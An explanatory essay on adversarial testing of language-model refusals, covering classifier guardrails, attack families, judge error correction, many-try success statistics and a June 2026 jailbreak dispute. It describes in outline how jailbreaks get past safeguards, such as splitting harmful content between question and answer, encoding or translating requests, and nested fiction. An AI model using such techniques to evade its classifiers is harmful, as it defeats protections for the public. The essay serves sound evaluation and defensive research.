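# What adversarial testing of a model's refusals can establish, and why it does not reveal the mechanism behind them

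## Refusals, adversarial prompts and two kinds of claim

Companies that offer large language models to the public want those models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Adversarial testing, which practitioners usually call red teaming, is the attempt to make these refusals fail. Testers send prompts designed to draw out an answer that the model is meant to withhold, and they keep a test record of what they tried and what came back. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these as their main empirical basis for oversight. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write that red teaming used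 to produce mostly qualitative findings about where a system was weak and now increasingly produces percentages.

People use those percentages to argue about how often refusals fail and about what causes the system to refuse. Adversarial testing can support conclusions about failure, within limits that depend on which system the testers attacked, which attacks they used and how long they tried. Testing alone does not reveal why the system refuses, partly because a deployed system has several parts that can each produce a refusal.

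### How a deployed system comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, including to decline harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the kind they rate highly. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a rule that an engineer wrote and others could look up.

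The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's message. A bank might use one to limit its assistant to banking, so the same model would refuse requests there that it answers elsewhere. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists both system prompts and RLHF as technical restrictions that attackers try to get around.

Many systems also have guardrails, separate components that block inputs or outputs around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the guardrails around Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. They are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a potentially harmful task or when the model produces potentially harmful output. When a classifier fires, the system blocks the response, notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately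 sets the classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. At launch, the system blocked almost all biology queries, so a block was evidence of a query's topic but very little evidence that any part of the system had rated the query dangerous.

Guardrails can account for most of the refusals in a test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a jailbreak success rate of 86% for an unguarded model and 4.4% with the first generation of classifiers. Of every 100 attacks, about 14 failed against the model alone, and roughly another 82 failed once the classifiers were in place. Those classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately, and attackers got past them by splitting the harmful content between question and answer so that each looked harmless. Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange" classifier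 that reads both together. The newer design also has a probe, a detector that takes little compute. It reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text) and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The probe makes it hard to separate the model from the guardrail, because the signal comes from inside the model but a separate component decides whether to block.

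Testers attack the target system, which consists of the model, its settings, the system prompt and the guardrails. The settings are included because they can affect whether a prompt is refused. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, so the same prompt can be refused on one try and answered on the next. Anthropic also lists access controls and offline monitoring among its safeguards, but these mostly limit who can use a model or catch misuse afterwards, and sending prompts alone may not test them.

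### Adversarial prompts and their families

An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes, or finds by computer search, to make a system answer a request it is meant to refuse. One that works is called a jailbreak, though NIST uses the word for the attempt, whether or not it works. Anthropic separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock an entire class. It also has a minor category for prompts that get past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, where the answer was unlikely to do harm.

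Attackers may write these prompts by hand, run optimisation programs that search for text likely to make the model comply, or have one language model propose prompts while a judge scores the target model's replies. The judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Multi-turn attacks spread the attempt over a conversation that begins with harmless-looking messages.

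How the prompts work is a separate matter, and researchers classify them differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, among them impersonation, persuasion and encoding. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, drew on 932 papers and sorted attacks by the layer of defence that each gets round:

- Instructional attacks try to override the instructions that the system already has.
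- Persuasion and deception attacks surround the request with a false purpose or a social appeal.
- Obfuscation attacks disguise the surface of the request so that filters miss it.
- Cross-modal attacks move the request out of plain text, for example into an image.
- Indirect injection plants instructions in outside material that the system reads during a task.
- Attacks on model internals exploit the model's architecture or internal representations.

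These labels reflect a general view of how each technique works. A successful obfuscation attack on a particular system does not establish that an input filter failed, since the system may not have one.

Because attacks vary so much, a statement that "2% of jailbreaks succeed" means very little unless the reader knows which families of attack were tested. Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, and found one well-known optimisation method under 29 different names. When they crossed the six techniques with four attacker goals, they found that the three main public benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 combinations. For attacks that aim at harmful output, the goal closest to refusal testing, the benchmark HarmBench covers four of the six techniques, two of them only in part.

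### Bounded and mechanistic claims

A bounded claim is about how often or how easily refusals fail, and is limited to a stated system, set of attacks, amount of effort and date. A mechanistic claim is about which internal process or component causes the refusals. When the two appear together in a safety report, readers can confuse them because both sound reassuring.

| | Bounded claim | Mechanistic claim |
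|---|---|---|
| Example | "No more than x% of attacks of this kind succeed" | "The model refuses because it recognises harm" |
| Untested prompt of the same kind | Succeeds with a chance of x% or less | Fails, as long as the model still recognises the harm |
| Untested prompt of a new kind | No prediction | Fails, on the same condition |
| Harmless prompt with alarming words | No prediction | Gets an answer, unless something else blocks it |

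The bounded claim gives an upper limit on the chance that one more prompt, drawn from the same source as the test prompts, will succeed. This limit does not depend on knowing why the earlier prompts failed. The claim does not identify which of the next thousand prompts will succeed, and it gives no limit for prompts translated into a language that the test left out.

The mechanistic claim is stronger. In less human terms, it means that some internal state of the model tracks whether a request is harmful and causes the refusal. If so, the translated prompt should fail too, as long as the state still responds to harm in the new language. When a jailbreak works, an investigator should find either that the state did not respond to the harm or that something stopped it from causing a refusal. A developer who knew this could predict some failures, which makes the claim attractive. But it can be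 false even of a system that has refused every harmful request. Fable 5's original biology block could stop harmful requests without any component distinguishing them from harmless ones.

Most published results take the bounded form. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests from a company that also runs red-teaming contests, reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it reports 1.4% on a benchmark of attacks aimed at getting help with chemical weapons and 2.9% on the equivalent benchmark for biological weapons.

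Such figures need a date because developers keep changing their systems, and a test run before a change describes a different system from the current one. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

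Even a bounded claim, such as "no more than x% of attacks succeed", goes beyond the test results. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements, such as "none of our prompts succeeded", which summarize the results of the attacks testers tried, from inferential ones, which extend those results to a wider population. The bounded claim is inferential, and it depends on how the testers chose their prompts and what the judge counted as success.

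Kaur's distinction between behavioural and structural safety resembles the one between bounded and mechanistic claims, but differs slightly. Behavioural safety is the refusal of specific formulations, while structural safety is robustness that carries over to rewordings and new families of attack. Structural safety is a much stronger property, but two systems could both have it for different reasons, and a mechanistic claim has to give the reason.

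### An invented test record

The following test record is invented, though its parts resemble real ones. All of it concerns one target system and one category of harm.

| Part of the test | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Sent 520 adversarial prompts (26 templates, 20 variants of each) and took one response to each | 0 of 520 succeeded |
| Expert campaigns | Had five experts attack the system independently | 1 of 5 found a working prompt |
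| Repeats | Sent that working prompt 20 times | 18 of 20 succeeded |

None of the attacks using fixed prompts succeeded (a null result). A campaign is one complete attempt by an adaptive attacker, who chooses each prompt based on earlier responses. The table counts each campaign once, though an expert may send hundreds of messages during it.

AdvBench, which Kaur calls one of the two most widely cited adversarial benchmarks, has 520 prompts. It is also common to build a large set by combining smaller ones, as *JailMeter* (2026) does when it crosses 60 questions with 11 jailbreak methods to get 660 prompts. Developers also supplement fixed prompts with longer attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate headings for static and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations. One good reason to do both is that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave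 in real situations, as Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper reported in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

In this system, refusal failed on 0 of 520 prompts, in 1 of 5 campaigns and in 18 of 20 repeats of a single prompt. Because these fractions count different things, it wouldn't make sense to combine them into one attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. The unit also makes a large difference in real data. In the public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of the participants' 5.7 million messages broke a model, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, managed at least one break. Even with zero successes in 520 prompts, the true failure rate could be above zero. How far above depends partly on whether 20 variants of one template count as 20 separate tests.

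A failure can be reliable and still be hard to find. The successful prompt works nine times in ten, but four of the five experts found nothing like it, and how hard it would be for a real attacker to find would depend on the skill and hours the fifth expert needed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures this difficulty by the cost in dollars of reliably jailbreaking a system into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers put four models through the same procedure. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft jailbreak ratings of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also take ease of discovery into account.

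The 520 refusals do not show which component refused. They could have come from the trained model, from a guardrail or from a mixture of the two. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants with the same underlying model and different safeguards. On one biology benchmark, every variant with full production safeguards refused, while an early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely did. Someone who had tested only the production variants would have seen only refusals, and could easily have attributed them to the model's training when the classifiers were responsible. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that benchmark.

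Even if the model refused all 520 prompts with every guardrail switched off, the test would not show why. The model might have an internal state that tracks harm, or it might be reacting to the topic or to the form of 26 familiar templates. The one prompt that worked does not show which explanation is right, because an attack can succeed whether the model fails to detect harm or detects it and answers anyway.

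## Defining what is measured before testing

To turn a test result such as 0 of 520 into a bounded claim, a tester has to say which wider quantity the claim is about, for example how often attacks would succeed after release. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand and the number from the test an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers of language models often report an estimate without saying what it estimates.

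### Four choices behind a success rate

Their framework has four elements. The success criterion, the distribution of goals and the conditions make up the threat model, and the aggregation rule turns individual outcomes into a single rate.

| Choice | What the testers decide | What stands in for it during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which responses count as a failure to refuse | The judge |
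| Distribution of goals | Which harmful requests matter, and how common each one is | The list of requests |
| Conditions | What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend | The attack methods, settings and limits |
| Aggregation rule | How outcomes for single responses combine into a rate | The counting procedure |

A goal here is the harmful request before an attacker disguises it. An attacker can write hundreds of prompts for one goal. A published attack success rate is often the share of goals for which at least one prompt worked, rather than the share of all prompts that worked.

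Testers seldom spell out the success criterion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues list four possible meanings of "success": the response breaks a policy, it lacks a refusal, it gives useful help towards the prohibited goal, or someone has shown that the task can be completed with it. The right choice depends on the harm. Instructions for a weapon may need to be correct before they help anyone, whereas a harassing message does harm as soon as it is sent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, counts attempted compliance as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. A tester who required working instructions would get a lower success rate from the same responses, and both rates would be correct.

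Some of the "harmful" requests on the list may also be harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to breach AI companies' usage policies, and found that models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Rates for different categories of harm are also hard to compare, since one category may contain easier requests than another.

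Test conditions include technical details that may seem minor. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) set up the same optimisation attack on a small Meta model in several reasonable ways. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the numerical precision of the weights and the template that formats the conversation. Without the system prompt, it was 47%.

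### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to measure) are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own estimand, so the requests must represent the stated goals and the judge must apply the stated criterion.

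Neither requirement has much to do with sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of prompts. A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't fix a bad comparison or a bad definition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, testers could define an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

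Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new attack, which varies the settings that control randomness, reached 89% of its goals on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, while an established optimisation attack reached 31%. But the optimisation attack got one response per goal. The new attack got 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the response most likely to count as harmful. The 89% therefore measures how often at least one of 392 tries works, while the 31% measures how often a single try works.

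### One try or many

The number of tries matters so much because an attack that rarely works on a single try can be very likely to work at least once over many. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per try and 392 tries, that is about 98%.

To see how much of the reported advantage came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the single-try success rate stayed at about 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries was much higher, and it grew as the settings allowed more randomness.

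The chances for individual requests explain the difference. With more randomness, many requests that had often worked began to work less often, while others that had practically never worked acquired a small chance of working. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Over 49 tries, however, a small chance is worth far more than no chance, so more requests succeeded at least once. (The smaller 7-billion-parameter model was less tidy: its single-try rate did rise noticeably with temperature.)

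Very different systems can therefore have the same average success rate. For example, two hypothetical systems could each face 100 requests and have a single-try success rate of 1%. In system A, every request has a 1% chance of working on each try, while in system B, one request always works and the other 99 never do.

| Tries per request | System A: requests with at least one success | System B: requests with at least one success |
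|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

The figures for system A are expected values. A test with one try per request can't distinguish the two systems, although they need different repairs. The developer of system B has one weak spot to find, while the developer of system A has to worry about any user willing to keep asking. An attacker who wants one particular answer from system B will probably never get it, but an attacker who would accept any of the hundred answers can try all the requests.

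In the invented test record, the testers took one response to each prompt, so 0 of 520 is a single-try result and does not show what would have happened on the fiftieth try. The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts.

Repeating undisguised requests also provides a baseline for judging whether a jailbreak technique adds anything. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model without disguising them, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu's team had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request. The best method reached 88% on that model, while most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, when a method scores well below plain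 repetition, these results don't show that its disguise helps.

The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, using 50 requests. One attack puts the request inside nested fictional stories, and the other rewords it repeatedly.

| Attack | Original limits | Success rate | Revised limits | Success rate |
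|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewording | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewording led by 32 points under the original limits and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. The change also left the rewording attack with fewer starting points, so its fall can't be attributed entirely to the number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the whole experiment to measure how much the figures vary between runs. Even so, a ranking that depends this much on the limits is a poor basis for calling one attack better than another.

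Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep single-try and many-try results separate, and to compare attacks at equal effort or equal success rates. They point out that many-try attacks may take few resources to run but be easy for a company to notice, since they involve many nearly identical prompts. Which kind of attack matters more depends on the attacker the test is meant to represent.

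### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed a perfect judge. A real judge misses some successful attacks and marks some unsuccessful ones as successful. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and its specificity is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it marks as unsuccessful. Testers estimate both by having people label a sample of responses and comparing those labels with the judge's.

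Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 reports a success rate of 3%, the formula gives a corrected rate of (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%. In a test of 1,000 responses, about 11 attacks would have succeeded. The judge would catch about 10 of those and add about 20 false alarms from the other 989 responses, for a total of 30 reported successes. Two thirds of the reported jailbreaks would be false alarms, even though the judge classifies almost every response correctly.

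When true successes are rare, false alarms outnumber the successes that the judge misses, even if the false-alarm rate is low. With the judge in this example, the observed rate is too high on average when the true rate is below about 17%. Systems with strong safeguards fall in that range, so uncorrected rates may make them look worse than they are.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the true rate would be zero if the specificity were 0.97 and about 2.2% if it were 0.99. A sample of 100 unsuccessful responses would contain, on average, three false alarms in the first case and one in the second, too small a difference to distinguish them reliably. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error that covers both the human-labelled sample and the test itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that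 the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

Such a correction can't help when the judge reports no successes, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number no matter how many the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case outside refusal testing, with AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The automated judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. For the invented record, someone should therefore read a sample of the 520 responses that the judge marked as refusals before relying on its count of zero successes.

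False alarms, like real successes, accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful responses, with independent errors, would count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 tries each, even if every attack had failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in 6,642 human labels for the responses of four open-weight models, and concluded that much of a popular many-try attack's apparent success came from the judge's false alarms. It also found that four widely used judges did little better than chance on average. That second result needs some care, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The sample also can't show how many successful attacks that first judge missed.

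A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because the judge raises more false alarms about the first system's responses and misses more successes among the second's. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so testers have to check its errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

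### What happens when testers change the judge

Several research teams have scored the same attacks with different judges to see how much the results change. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests for each attack on each model. One judge was a keyword rule that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Translating the request into a less widely used language was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the keyword rule (144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%), but the least successful according to the language model (4 of 150, or 2.7%).

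Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of the Vicuna responses to the translated requests. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains neither a refusal nor help, so the keyword rule correctly detected the absence of refusal phrases, but that was the wrong thing to look for. The judges also differed in more than strictness. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attacks 62.7% but the fiction attack zero, while the language model gave the fiction attack 37.3%. Without a full set of human labels, the study can't establish how often each judge was wrong.

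The choice of judge mattered just as much when the team asked Llama 2 the plain requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% by the keyword rule, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Even by the lowest figure, a single refusal is not reliable evidence that the model will keep refusing, since none of these requests succeeded on a single try according to either the keyword rule or the language model.

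In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that automatically attacks a model and reports success rates. They kept the prompts and responses fixed and compared the verdicts of Garak's judges, which are mostly simple rules, with those of a language model. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In those 22 categories, the language model agreed with a separate AI verifier 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72% of the time, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. The verifier matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200, but one of the researchers supplied those labels. Garak also tests for faults other than failed refusals, such as inventing software packages that don't exist, so these disagreement figures may not apply to a test of refusals alone.

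Specialised judges also disagree with each other. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.27 million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. They suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

The choice of judge seems to affect the ranking of models less than the measured attack success rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and a language-model judge. The success rates differed, but the rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Vicuna was also the most vulnerable of the three models under every judge that Nguyen and colleagues used. But the ranking can change, especially in a comparison of only two systems. Chouldechova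 and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by a rule. When judged by a language model, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### What to write down first

Testers can rarely repair these problems afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because existing records lacked the necessary detail. Testers who leave the definitions open can also choose, once they have seen the results, whichever judge or counting rule makes the system look best. The following list draws on their recommendations and on the records that Nguyen and colleagues ask for. All of it should be in writing before anyone sends the first prompt:

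- What counts as a success, including how to treat partial answers and answers that comply but get the facts wrong.
- Which harmful goals the test is meant to represent, how the testers will choose the requests, and who will check that answering each one would really meet the success criterion.
- Which system the testers will attack, with the model version, system prompt, temperature and other settings, and which guardrails are on.
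- What the attacker knows and can use, which families of attack the test covers, and whether the testers may tune an attack on the same requests that they will use to report its success.
- The limits on effort, counting responses, separate searches and calls to any helper models, together with the rule for when to stop.
- Whether the rate will count responses, goals or whole campaigns, how many tries each one gets, and how the testers will average across categories of different sizes.
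- The baseline, which should include the undisguised requests with the same settings and as many tries as the attack gets.
- The judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, how it will choose among several responses, and whether the attack itself uses the same judge to guide its search.
- How many responses people will label to check the judge, with some from every system and type of attack, and with some that the judge marked as unsuccessful.
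- What the testers will save, which should include every prompt, response and verdict in order, as well as failed calls and retries.
- How many times they will repeat the complete test, since 100 responses within one run do not show how much the result would change in another.

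## What a successful attack establishes

In the invented test record, one of the five experts found a prompt that drew out a harmful answer, and the same prompt worked again in 18 of 20 repeats. A reproduced success like this establishes that this system, with these settings, can produce this output in response to this prompt. The claim is narrow, but it holds regardless of how the testers chose their prompts and despite the 520 refusals in the same record.

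A single confirmed success refutes any claim that the system always refuses such requests, but not a claim that it refuses 99% of them.

| Open question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| How often do attacks succeed? | A rate measured over a defined set of attacks |
| Does the technique work on other requests? | Trials on requests that the attacker did not use to develop it |
| Would the answer help an attacker? | Expert review, and a comparison with what other tools provide |
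| Which component failed? | Tests with individual safeguards switched on and off |
| Why did it fail? | Evidence about what happens inside the system |

### A reliable prompt and a vulnerable system

The prompt succeeded in 18 of 20 tries, an observed success rate of 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 68% to 99%. If the true success rate were 68%, the prompt would succeed 18 or more times in 20 tries only about 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody changes the system between them.

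It also leaves out the try on which the expert discovered the prompt. The expert kept the prompt because it had worked, so that try was certain to be a success, and only new tries show how reliable a chosen prompt is. Leaving out the discovery try matters more when a program searches through thousands of prompts and keeps the best, since some of those will have done well by luck.

The 90% applies only to someone who already has the prompt. The same method gives an interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the chance that a campaign finds one, based on one success in five, and even this assumes that the five experts resemble the attackers of interest. The record therefore gives a fair estimate of how well one prompt works but almost no information about how vulnerable the system is, because the 20 repeats would look the same whether there were one such prompt or thousands.

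### Four checks on a reported jailbreak

The first check is to reproduce the attack on the same version of the system, with the same settings and safeguards. Failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the original report was wrong, because a prompt that works 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, and the developer may have changed the system since. Testers should also send the undisguised request as a baseline, because the model may not refuse it.

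*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US government agencies reproduce each reported attack along with variants of it. Variants help show whether the attack's success depends on its exact wording, and that dependence affects how easily a developer can block the attack.

Next, someone other than the attacker should judge whether the answer is harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. The researchers had every apparent success judged again independently, because at that scale even a judge that rarely raises false alarms would report many jailbreaks that never happened. The second judgement can't recover successes that the first judge missed,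 but those aren't needed to show that jailbreaks exist.

The second judge also needs to be independent of the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and says that companies listen to its findings but contest their severity. Researchers who receive money or credit for jailbreaks have an incentive to overstate severity.

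The third check is breadth. Testers apply the technique to other requests, first in the same category of harm and then in different ones, and they choose those requests before seeing any results. Until they do this, they know only that the technique works on at least one request, and it could be narrow or universal.

The term "universal" has no fixed meaning. A technique that unlocks a wide range of cyberattack tasks would be universal by Anthropic's definition but would fall in the middle of the scale CNAS proposes, below one that works across several domains. CNAS would also record whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. A jailbreak that works at one length may not work at the next, but attackers can sometimes extend it quickly. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute developed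 a single-turn jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days.

Finally, testers give the same task to weaker models and other available tools. If those do equally well, this answer gave the attacker little that was new. That conclusion applies only to the tasks tested, because two models can both solve an easy problem when only one of them could solve a hard one.

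### How much capability survives a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may comply but give a poor answer. Elaborate disguises can make a request harder for the model to understand, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance the jailbreak tax. If the tax were always high, a developer could argue that successful jailbreaks do limited harm.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that argument at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured how well the models answered five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. The models would normally answer these questions because they were harmless, so any drop in accuracy came from the jailbreak rather than from a refusal to discuss the topic. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score,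 as a determined attacker would. They repeated this without a jailbreak to get the baseline.

The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy (20.4 percentage points). The strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, baseline and jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, baseline and jailbroken |
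|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

About two thirds of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions. On the other four sets, its average loss is only about three percentage points. This is partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and stronger models are better at decoding it. The researchers found that decoding success correlated closely with accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

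One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by just 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got between 92% and 100% of them past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. These percentages count all exchanges that the classifier did not block, which could include refusals by the model itself, so they do not show how many exchanges contained a useful harmful answer.

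The main results have similar limits. Zhu and colleagues assume that performance on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones, and they studied only Claude models. Most of their 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the classifiers that Anthropic currently uses, so an attacker couldn't simply use one to get these scores from a deployed system. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, where the model used tools and delegated work to other agents, the average loss across nine jailbreaks was much larger, at 40%. The researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks to that setting, and a better adaptation might preserve more capability.

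These results undermine the general assumption that jailbreaking makes a model much weaker. Establishing that a particular jailbreak is dangerous still requires testing that attack on that model with the relevant kind of task.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from one reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

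On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

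On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including residents of the United States and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

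Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company gave three main facts in support:

- The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.
- The vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.
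- Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic concluded that the finding did not justify a recall, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. Its later tests strengthened the second point, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable models, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model in the comparison, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

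This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique was narrow. The earlier search for universal jailbreaks couldn't show how broadly a newly discovered technique would work. Testers would have to try it on harder vulnerabilities and other cyberattack tasks to find out, and neither of Anthropic's June accounts describes such a test.

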